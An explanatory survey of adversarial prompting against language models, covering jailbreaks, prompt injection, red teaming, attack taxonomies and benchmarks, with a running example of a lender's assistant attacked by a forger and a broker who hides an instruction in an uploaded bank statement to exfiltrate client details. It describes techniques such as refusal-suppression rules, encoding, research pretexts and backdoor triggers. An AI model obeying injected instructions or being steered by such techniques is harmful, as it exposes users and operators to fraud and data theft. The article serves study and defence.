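# Adversarial prompting of language models: its goals, why it works and how it is measured

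## What adversarial prompting is

Adversarial prompting is the deliberate writing of inputs that make a language model do something its developer or operator meant to prevent, or reveal something they did not mean it to reveal. A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it has received; ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is whoever builds a service on it, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. An adversarial prompt may be one sentence, a conversation over many turns, or a string of characters that is meaningless to a human reader. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes role-play, changes of language, encoded text, slow persuasion and suffixes found by automated search.

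People who write adversarial prompts have four goals. Some want harmful outputs, such as instructions that would help someone commit a crime. Some want to bypass guardrails, the measures a developer or operator has set up to stop unwanted output. Others want hidden information, such as the operator's private instructions or personal data that the model memorised in training. Others want to reveal bias by bringing out differences in how a model treats groups of people.

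### What a model receives and how it answers

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens $x_{1:n}$ and gives a probability $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$ to every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is then a product:

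$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each token of a model's reply depends on all the text before it, including the reply so far. A refusal is one of many possible continuations. Training can make a refusal very likely, and an attacker looks for an input that makes another continuation more likely than a refusal.

When a chatbot user types a question, the model receives a longer text called its context. In the simple case that Zou and colleagues describe, the context starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that the user usually does not see. The user's question, the only part the user controls, comes next, followed by a marker after which the model writes its answer. Many products now also add documents fetched from a database, web pages, the results of tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and the model's earlier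 replies. Each part has a role, a label that marks it as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model.

Those labels are in the same stream of tokens as everything else. Many security flaws in these products arise because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

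Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token over huge amounts of internet text, which does not teach it to act as an assistant or refuse requests. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce outputs that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this further training to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT without changing the architecture. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably than GPT-3.

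Developers use similar methods for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. This training has to counteract pre-training, because internet text contains a good deal of objectionable material and the model has learned to continue that too. Developers also try to teach models which instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out a chain of command for reconciling instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* names the parties in it as OpenAI, the developers who build on its models, and users. Other guardrails operate outside the model, such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, limits on the number of queries, and monitoring for abuse.

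### What falls outside the term

Adversarial prompting begins when a model refuses a plain request and someone tries to get around the refusal. Someone who requests a scam email in ordinary words and gets one has misused the model but has not attacked it. Zou and colleagues observed in 2023 that public chatbots already refused some obviously inappropriate requests when asked directly. An attack still contains the plain request, called the base prompt, which is what the attacker wants answered. A tester who never tries the base prompt alone cannot tell how much the attack technique contributed.

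Adversarial prompting uses the same skills as prompt engineering, the craft of wording inputs so that a model does a task well, but differs in intent. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attack language models. One said that prompt engineering gets the model to do what you want, while red teaming gets it to do something you want and its creators did not. However, six participants called their adversarial work "prompt engineering", more than used any other name, and the study found no clear boundary between intended and adversarial use. This complicates any definition based on what the developer meant, because a developer may never have considered the case at hand.

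Adversarial prompting requires only the ability to send queries to a model or to edit a document it will later read. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. Other attacks require access to the training data or the weights. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts material into the text from which the model will learn. In fine-tuning circumvention, someone who can alter the weights trains the model to stop refusing requests. An attack can also combine poisoning with prompting. Vassilev and colleagues describe training data poisoned so that the finished model will comply with any request when a particular word or phrase is typed into it.

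### The terms of art

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to do what its guardrails are meant to block. Most jailbreaks are narrow or short-lived. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more valuable to an attacker, who doesn't have to find a new technique for each request.

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to treat it as an instruction with more authority than its source has. Suppose a company offers a translation service by pasting each customer's text beneath a fixed instruction to translate it. If a customer submits a command, the model may follow it instead of translating it. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, so the user may be the victim. The boundary between jailbreaking and prompt injection is disputed. Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking sometimes as a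 goal of prompt injection and sometimes as a subclass of it.

The harm a successful attack can do depends on what the model has access to. A jailbroken chatbot without tools only produces text. Many models now run as agents, where software carries out the actions a model's output calls for and feeds the results back into its context. Natanzi and Tang point out that in an agent, the same jailbreak can become a command to read, write, send or execute.

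Red teaming is organised testing in which people or programs play the attacker. The phrase comes from military war games, where the red team played the enemy. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) includes repair in the definition: testers probe a model for harmful outputs, and the developer then updates the model to avoid them. A red teamer and a criminal may type exactly the same words, and the difference between them is what happens to the result.

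A threat model is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Security researchers distinguish a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights, from a black-box attacker, who can only send prompts and read replies. Natanzi and Tang further distinguish between an ordinary black-box user, an adversary who submits many queries and adjusts each one based on the last response, and someone who never prompts the model but controls a web page or email that it will read. Without a threat model, the claim that a system "resists jailbreaks" is vague, because it could mean that the system withstood ten minutes of typing by a curious user or a month of automated search.

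### How the field began

The word "adversarial" came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label of their choosing. Formally, for an image $x$ and a target label $l$, they minimised the size of a perturbation $r$ subject to $f(x+r)=l$, where $f$ is the classifier. The changes they found were too small to notice, but the network labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". They named the altered images adversarial examples.

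On handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the images hard to read still left a classifier right about half the time. Perturbations less than a tenth as large, but designed to cause errors, reduced its accuracy to zero. Networks trained on entirely different pictures also misclassified some of the altered images, so the weakness was not specific to one network. Researchers have worked on attacks, defences and explanations ever since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still studies the same phenomenon.

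Text was harder to attack this way, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short sequences that would work in front of any input. They used a model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the model's error, to suggest which tokens to swap. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy on the pairs where it does follow from 89.94% to 0.55%. A four-word trigger made GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, produce racist text after harmless openings, and a trigger found on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. Wallace and colleagues also used the triggers to diagnose what models had learned. The words that broke the sentence-pair models matched known quirks of the training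 data, which suggested that the models had learned those quirks instead of the task.

Microsoft had already taken down its chatbot Tay in 2016, after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as the kind of failure that hand-written tests miss, and automates the search for such failures. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. Training the questioner by reinforcement learning to provoke offence raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the same word, because it kept exploiting one weak spot. Other runs found memorised training data and groups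 of people whom the chatbot discussed more offensively than others, so the study addressed three of the four goals.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers hold 38,961 adversarial conversations with models of three sizes and four types, and rate their own success. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. Models that drafted sixteen answers and showed only the least harmful were the hardest to attack at every size, though often because they were evasive. Adding fourteen examples of good conduct to a model's context made it no harder to attack. This contradicted the team's earlier results from fixed test questions, where such examples had looked effective. It is an early sign that a defence that passes a static test can still fail against people who adapt.

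The term "prompt injection" appeared on Twitter in May 2022 but became common that September, after Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, posted examples in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection, an old flaw in which a program pastes a user's input into a database command and the database executes part of it. He also showed that an injected instruction could make a model print its hidden prompt, and within days Twitter users were doing this to a recruitment company's bot. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but four days after his first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he had "no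 idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and screenshots of jailbreaks that people had written by hand spread on social media. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that a program could generate jailbreaks automatically. It searched for a suffix that, when added to a harmful request, made the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. They ran the search on small models whose weights anyone can download, and on one of these, Vicuna, it elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models that they could only query. The success rate reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models at the time, but only 2.1% on Claude. Earlier research on images had found that an attack built on one network often works on another, and these results showed that attacks could also transfer to chatbots trained to refuse harmful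 requests.

With automation, someone still had to define what counted as failure. Perez and colleagues had relied on an existing idea of offensive text. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) addressed the case where testers do not know in advance what harm they are looking for. The testers first explore what the model produces, then build a measure of harm from what they find, and then train a program to attack the model.

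### Who does it, and why

Developers attack their own models to find faults before their users do. Government bodies also take part, and staff of the American and British AI institutes helped write the NIST taxonomy. Academic groups and independent evaluators test models they did not build, often warning the companies before publishing their findings, as Zou and colleagues warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Some companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws. Vassilev and colleagues consider both bounties and expert red teaming useful for evaluation, but caution that current evaluations may underestimate what someone with more time, resources or luck could achieve.

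Hobbyists have practised adversarial prompting from the start. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie and colleagues interviewed people who attacked language models, including research scientists, a game designer, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a weed farm. Most did it in their own time, typically spending between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attempt. They often cited curiosity and fun ("Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!"). Others had a professional interest or enjoyed the attention a good screenshot brought them. Many were also worried. One wanted to show the public that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control. Another hoped to convince companies not to build certain products as long as prompt injection has no fix.

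The participants disagreed about which failures matter. Offensive language got most of the press coverage, but several participants doubted that it was the real danger, and one thought it commercially important but of little theoretical interest. They worried more about automated hacking, misinformation and the takeover of systems that run on natural language.

Inie and colleagues recruited people who shared their attacks openly, and they concede that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. Their account of motives therefore covers hobbyists and professionals. Criminals appear in it only through participants' fears of phone scams, tailored phishing messages, and bots that try every known exploit on every website around the clock.

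## The four goals and how attacks are classified

Suppose a lender puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about personal loans. The system prompt contains the lender's approval threshold, a monthly income of 2,400 euros, and instructions to keep that figure secret and not to help anyone forge documents. Applicants often mention their names when they ask for advice, and nobody at the lender has checked whether the advice changes with the name. People with any of the four goals would find a target in this assistant.

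### What each goal would seek

Someone who wants a harmful output might ask an assistant for help making a fake pay slip. The attack succeeds if the reply would help a forger, so it has failed if the assistant agrees to help but only explains what a pay slip is. A lender who accepts the forgery lends money against income that doesn't exist. Other lenders may lose money too, because the same pay slip can be used again.

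Someone who wants to bypass the guardrails is trying to overcome the refusal itself. The attempt succeeds if the assistant does what it declined to do when asked plainly, and the content hardly matters. A tester can show this harmlessly by getting the assistant to produce a fake pay slip for a cartoon duck, but someone else could use the same technique to make one for a real person.

An attacker who wants hidden information tries to learn the lender's threshold of 2,400 euros. The lender's testers can easily judge whether the attack succeeded because they know the threshold. An outsider can't, because the model may well produce a plausible but wrong figure. Learning only that the threshold is above 2,000 euros would be a partial success. The lender bears most of the harm, since applicants who know the threshold can tailor what they declare.

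To reveal bias, a tester sends the same question many times, changing only the name in it, and compares the advice. The tester needs a difference that persists over many pairs of replies, because a model can give two different answers to the same question even when the name stays the same. The bias harms applicants who receive worse advice, although they did not attack the model. The tester may have no refusal to get around, but the work is adversarial because the tester searches for the names, questions and wordings that reveal the difference.

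One goal often serves another. A forger whose request is refused needs a bypass to get the pay slip, while a red teamer might stop at the bypass and report it. Hidden information also helps the forger, who can use the threshold to decide what income to print on the pay slip and the exact wording of the ban to write a request that avoids it. In their taxonomy for NIST (2025), Vassilev and colleagues make a similar point about model extraction, in which an attacker queries a model to work out its architecture or weights, often as a step towards attacks that need this knowledge. Even a bias tester may need a bypass if the assistant declines to estimate anyone's chances of approval. A log that allows only one goal per attack can't record these connections.

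### Goal, technique, path and access

An attack's goal is separate from its technique, delivery path and access, though descriptions of attacks often confuse them. The technique is how the attacker writes the text, for instance by inventing a role for the model, appealing to authority or encoding the request. The delivery path is how the text reaches the model. An attacker can type it into the chat or plant it in outside content such as a document or web page. Access is what the attacker can see and change, which ranges from a chat box to the model's weights.

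Each of the four can vary while the others stay fixed. The forger can present the pay slip as a prop for a film or write the request in code, and still want the same pay slip. A dishonest broker who wants the assistant to recommend his own expensive loans could hide an instruction in a bank statement that he prepares for a client, who then uploads it. If the broker typed the same words into the chat himself, his goal and technique would be the same but the path would be different.

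*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that an attack's technique and goal are separate. In the study, 48 master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. Their nine tasks covered all four goals and included eliciting gender and ethnic bias, obtaining harmful information, making the model break an arbitrary rule in its system prompt, and making it reveal a hidden word. Of 1,364 conversations, 185 succeeded. Giving the request a harmless-looking purpose, such as academic research, was the only technique that worked at least once on every task. An investigator who sees this technique in a transcript can therefore infer little from it about the attacker's goal.

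The goal still affected the difficulty. Students succeeded in 48% of attempts on the arbitrary rule, compared with about 14% across all tasks. Requests that used no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations. These rates come from one small model and are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

Access is the easiest of the four to misdescribe, because making an attack and using it can require different levels of access. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the suffix search by Zou and colleagues, needs a model's weights, but anyone can paste the finished suffix into another model's chat box. Someone at the lender who reads that GCG is a "white-box attack" might wrongly conclude that an assistant with secret weights is safe from it.

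The separation also matters for defence. A filter on outputs may catch a fake pay slip however the attacker asked for it. Screening uploaded files might stop the broker but does nothing about typed requests. A limit on queries mostly hinders people who need many attempts.

Most existing taxonomies mix how an attack is constructed with other properties, such as its goal or delivery path. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) reviewed 1,488 categories from 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for prompt injection and jailbreaks. They found that 779 described how an attacker constructs the text, while the other 709 described something else. Their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, classifies construction alone and records the rest separately. It has six broad classes, such as disguising the source of an instruction or making it hard for filters to read, and one attack can have several labels.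 In the benchmarks they labelled, the median attack template (the text of an attack without the specific request) used two classes and three narrower techniques.

### A matrix of 507 entries

The largest attempt to map published attacks is *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack from 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. They merged the resulting 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted these into a taxonomy with 507 entries. Seventy-seven of the entries are methods for finding attacks, such as GCG, and 106 don't come from any of the 932 papers. The team added those 106 from other security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do.

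Each entry belongs in a matrix whose rows are the attacker's targets. Iyer and colleagues took the rows from STRIDE, a checklist that software engineers use to identify threats. The fake pay slip falls under safety bypass, and the leaked threshold falls under information exfiltration. System and tool hijacking covers cases where the model takes actions instead of only writing text. If the assistant could update the lender's records, an attack that made it mark an unverified income as verified would belong in this row.

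Service disruption, which makes a system slow, expensive or useless, is not one of the four goals. In one attack that Iyer and colleagues cite, models generated up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens and still answered correctly. A tester who read only the lender's answers would miss such an attack, even though it would raise the bill.

The columns group techniques by the defence they get past. Instructional attacks disrupt the order of priority among instructions, persuasion targets the model's safety training, and obfuscation gets past input filters. Cross-modal attacks use images, audio or video. Indirect injection comes through outside content, and attacks on model internals exploit the model's architecture or internal representations.

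| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 | 68 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |
| Total | 110 | 122 | 132 | 61 | 49 | 33 | 507 |

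The safety bypass category contains 377 entries, or 74% of the total. It combines two of the four goals: producing harmful output and bypassing safeguards for its own sake. As models have gained tools, the category's share of distinct attacks has fallen from 92% in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while the share of system and tool hijacking has risen from 5% to 16%.

The columns mix an attack's technique with the path it takes and the access it needs. Indirect injection is a path, and some attacks on model internals require the weights. This mixing helps explain the zero in the cell for safety bypass by indirect injection. Suppose persuasive text in the broker's document led the assistant to produce a fake pay slip. The attack would belong in two columns because it would use persuasion and arrive indirectly. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have demonstrated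 such attacks, and attribute the empty cell to the need to defeat two defences at once.

The counts are fairly reliable for rows and less so for individual cells. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reclassified 200 attacks, it put 94.5% of them in the same row and 80.5% in the same cell. The collection of papers is also incomplete. It contained only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers in an independent survey's references, though the techniques from the other 18 had reached the taxonomy through papers that cited them.

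### What the benchmarks test

Iyer and colleagues built the matrix to find out how much of it is covered by public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases for comparing systems. HarmBench has 18 attack methods and 510 harmful behaviours. InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629 cases) test whether agents follow instructions planted in the results of their tools.

HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. HarmBench covers four in the safety-bypass row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, indirect injection for hijacking and for exfiltration. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells. None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption or model internals. Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but this is true only when HarmBench is compared with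 the other two.

The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight, including the five empty ones. Coverage is about 80% when cells are weighted by their number of entries, because the benchmarks concentrate on the attacks that researchers study most. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because weighting by entries would discount neglected threats. That is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on how the taxonomy divides attacks into cells. For example, the cell for exfiltration by indirect injection has no entries, yet 544 of InjecAgent's cases belong there. Researchers have plainly studied such attacks, so the cell must be empty because of how the taxonomy classifies them.

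A benchmark can also cover a cell with only a narrow range of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis found that InjecAgent's templates drew almost entirely on two of the researchers' six classes of construction, and AgentDojo's on four. Neither benchmark had a template that put the model in a fictional situation or gave it a persona. They also sampled templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and adapted to its defences. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of these, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates. This is only one competition, but it suggests that a good score on a fixed set of injections may not predict resistance to attackers who can see what gets blocked.

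### Bias has no row

None of the matrix's four rows covers bias, and the way Iyer and colleagues built it made that likely. They drew on STRIDE, a list of security breaches, and instructed Gemini to skip failures that no adversary deliberately triggers. The columns sort attacks by the defence they defeat, and a tester who swaps one applicant's name for another defeats none. A racist joke coaxed out of the lender's assistant would count as a safety bypass, but the matrix has no cell for a steady tendency to tell some applicants to apply now and others with the same finances to wait.

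The lender could therefore run tests in all 24 cells, reach 100% coverage, and still not know whether names affect its advice, because the coverage figure's denominator doesn't include that question. The matrix also doesn't show how much researchers have worked on bias.

### How other taxonomies divide the field

According to the OECD, the NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal (violating availability, integrity or privacy), capabilities and access, and knowledge of the learning process. For generative AI it adds a fourth goal, misuse, which Cisco describes as using a model's abilities for harmful purposes. The fake pay slip is misuse. The leaked threshold exposes no personal data, but it fits best under privacy because NIST also counts the loss of confidential information about a model as a privacy violation. The headings for generative AI are less tidy because they place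 prompt injection next to misuse, although Cisco describes direct prompting as one way to cause misuse.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of risks for developers. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten categories of the 2026 edition. Prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which concerns systems that can do too much on their own. Further down are unbounded consumption, which is closely related to service disruption, and hidden context exposure, which would cover a leak of the lender's threshold. The categories overlap because some name an attack, some a consequence and some a design flaw. If the broker's document made the assistant reveal the threshold, the lender could file the incident under two categories. The overlap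 matters little in a checklist, but it makes the list a poor basis for counting incidents. The ranking doesn't measure frequency either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) points out that prompt injection leads the list despite relatively few recorded incidents.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has a narrower scheme. Damianakis and Psounis say it sorts single-turn jailbreaks by how they manipulate the model and assigns each attack to only one category, which makes counting easy. The scheme doesn't cover agents or attacks that build up over a conversation, though the Italian students' conversations averaged almost three adversarial prompts each.

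In *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives*, Wang, Walter and colleagues (2025) list each attack's objective (privacy breach, integrity compromise, availability disruption or misuse), target component, name and technique in separate columns. For a jailbreak, for example, the objective is misuse, the component is prompts and the technique is prompt injection. This comes closest to the separation the lender needs, although the technique column still partly records path, since indirect prompt injection has its own entry there.

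It is also the only one of these schemes that mentions bias in defining an objective; OWASP's ten categories don't include it. Wang and colleagues define integrity compromise as manipulating a model into incorrect or biased outputs, for example by slipping biased data into the training set. The lender's problem is different because its tester is looking for a fault that exists without any attack, such as the assistant treating names unequally.

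### One attack, many names

Researchers may use different names for the same attack. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for GCG across 376 papers, and 11 names for AutoDAN, a method that evolves readable jailbreaks, across 259 papers. A search for one name misses papers that use the others, and readers can mistake an old attack for a new one. Conversely, the taxonomy groups 126 distinct attacks under a single entry for altered images.

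The most consequential disagreement is about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, treat jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection and call their tests of human-written and automated jailbreaks "direct prompt injection". IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls them "two distinct techniques" but says each can help the other. Iyer and colleagues reserve "prompt injection" for text that arrives through outside content. Damianakis and Psounis hold that the categories overlap but neither contains the other. In their account, a jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training, while an injection overrides instructions from an application or user, and so can only happen where such instructions exist.

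The broad use has some justification. Developers rank their own safety rules above the operator's instructions, and the operator's above the user's, so a jailbreak looks like another case of text overriding something that outranks it. The practical reason to keep the terms separate is that a defence against one kind of attack may not stop the other. A model that perfectly separated the lender's instructions from the text of uploaded files would defeat the broker, but it would not stop the forger, who types his request openly as a user.

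The choice of definition changes the statistics. The table applies three of the definitions to the lender's problems and to one attack on a model with no system prompt.

| Attack | Downey-Webb and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks the assistant into revealing the threshold | injection | information disclosure | injection |
| A user talks the assistant into making a fake pay slip | injection (jailbreak) | jailbreak | injection and jailbreak |
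| The broker's document makes the assistant recommend his loans | injection | injection | injection |
| A user talks a model with no system prompt into making a fake pay slip | injection (jailbreak) | jailbreak | jailbreak |
| Injections in total | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Published figures also depend on how the terms are defined. Iyer and colleagues have 316 entries for jailbreaking and 47 for prompt injection, and a broader definition of injection would move many of the jailbreaking entries into the injection group. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OWASP's top category also includes jailbreaks, so "prompt injection is the leading risk" covers more attacks in OWASP's ranking than it would under Iyer and colleagues' definition. Damianakis and Psounis judged 20 of the 24 attack templates in Agent-SafetyBench, a test set for agents, to be jailbreaks aimed at safety training. All 24 templates together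 appear to cover all six of their classes of construction, but the four that count as injections under their definition cover only one.

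## How following instructions makes a model vulnerable

The lender's assistant is useful because it follows written instructions, and the broker's attack depends on the same ability. The broker only has to get a sentence into the assistant's context and have the model act on it, without finding a bug in the lender's software.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose the assistant can also open files and send emails. A client uploads a bank statement and asks whether it is complete. The model outputs a request to open the file, and the software around the model opens it and adds its text to the context under a tool label. The model then continues the whole context, including the statement. If the broker has hidden an instruction in the statement to email him the client's details, a request to send that email may become the most likely continuation, even though the broker never opened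 the chat. The software sends the email with the lender's permissions, because it receives only the request and not the reason for it.

An agent that browses the web reads far more text from strangers. In a post about its browser agent, Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible route for an attack.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains why sending commands and data separately prevents SQL injection but wouldn't prevent prompt injection. A database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, whether the earlier tokens were commands or data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged program that people without its privileges can get to act for them. He thinks it quite possible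 that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

The stream does contain boundaries between messages, though. As Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, current systems put special tokens between messages, followed by the name of the role. If a user or a web page includes the same characters, the system breaks them into ordinary tokens, so an attacker can imitate a boundary but can't insert a real one. A model can tell who sent a message by looking back to the last special token and reading the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needs only two layers to do this without error in any conversation up to a fixed length.

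Nothing forces a trained model to work this way. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write out what happens at a position $c$ where the model settles something important, such as whether to call a tool:

$$\tilde{h}_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector for the token at position $j$, $W_V$ is a learned matrix, and $\alpha_{cj}$ is the attention weight from position $c$ to position $j$. The first sum runs over trusted text and the second over untrusted text, and the model adds them together. The second sum disappears only if the model gives the untrusted text no attention, and then it couldn't read the bank statement. Unlike a database, which has a fixed rule for what data may do, a language model has to learn from examples how far the second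 sum should influence its actions.

### Training that pulls two ways

Attacks like the forger's don't depend on passing off data as instructions. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that they exploit "competing objectives". Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that makes these objectives conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or producing very unlikely text.

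One of their attacks added rules to a harmful request that banned the usual wording of a refusal. They argue that instruction training makes the model follow these rules, which lowers the probability of the tokens that begin a refusal, and that once the model has begun an answer, pre-training makes it likely to continue. They tested the attack on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. GPT-4 answered 3% of the plain requests and 25% of those with the rules attached. When the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers, it answered none. The effect therefore came from the content of the rules, not their length or strangeness.

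The other failure mode Wei and colleagues describe, mismatched generalisation, arises because safety training covers a narrower range of text than pre-training. A model may have learned to read an encoding without learning to refuse requests written in it. A fix for one kind of attack can also leave a model open to others. In their tests, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless request in the same role-play format, but at least one other attack worked for each of the 32 requests.

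They argued that larger models wouldn't resolve the conflict, because it comes from the training objective. The method used to train InstructGPT rewards a model for staying close to its pre-trained version, so safety must always be traded against something else. They could test this only indirectly because they couldn't examine the internals of GPT-4 or Claude.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses both failure modes, and gives claims of an educational or research purpose as an example of competing objectives. This fits the Italian students' results, in which such claims worked on the widest range of tasks. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, state the two aims as separate conditions and require a reply to meet both. They note that for some questions, an accurate answer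 to an honest user fails the second condition.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) provide better evidence about the trade-off in *IH-Challenge*. They trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions, then repeated the training without the exercises that penalise needless refusals. Resistance to attacks rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, so the objectives do compete. However, when training included all the exercises and the system prompt contained a safety policy, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% in the original model to 0.7%, while helpfulness held steady. How much helpfulness a model loses in becoming safer depends heavily on its training data, and Wei and colleagues' argument doesn't show that any fixed amount of vulnerability must remain.

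### Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

When a model obeys an instruction in a web page, it may have identified the source correctly but ignored it, or it may have failed to identify it correctly. The output looks the same either way. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the models' internals to find out which happens in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML.

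Ye and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, the vectors it computes for each token. To train them, they took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in turn in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool labels. Since the words were identical, a probe could tell the versions apart only by the label's effect on the activations. Real conversations would have made poor training data because user messages also sound like users, so a probe could learn the style and ignore the label.

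"Reasoning" here means the working text, or chain of thought (CoT), that many models write before they answer. For a token $t$ with activation $h_t$, the probe gives a score:

$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{CoT} \mid h_t)$$

The researchers then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role, while user and assistant text scored 3% and 5%. The reasoning still scored 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. In the latter case, its score for the user role was only 2%. The probe had learned only to identify labels but was responding to style, which suggests that the model represents labels and style in much the same way.

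The same happened with text that sounds like a user wrote it. In 200 real conversations on each of four models, user messages placed under a tool label still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool text. The broker creates this situation when he hides an instruction that reads like something the client might have typed.

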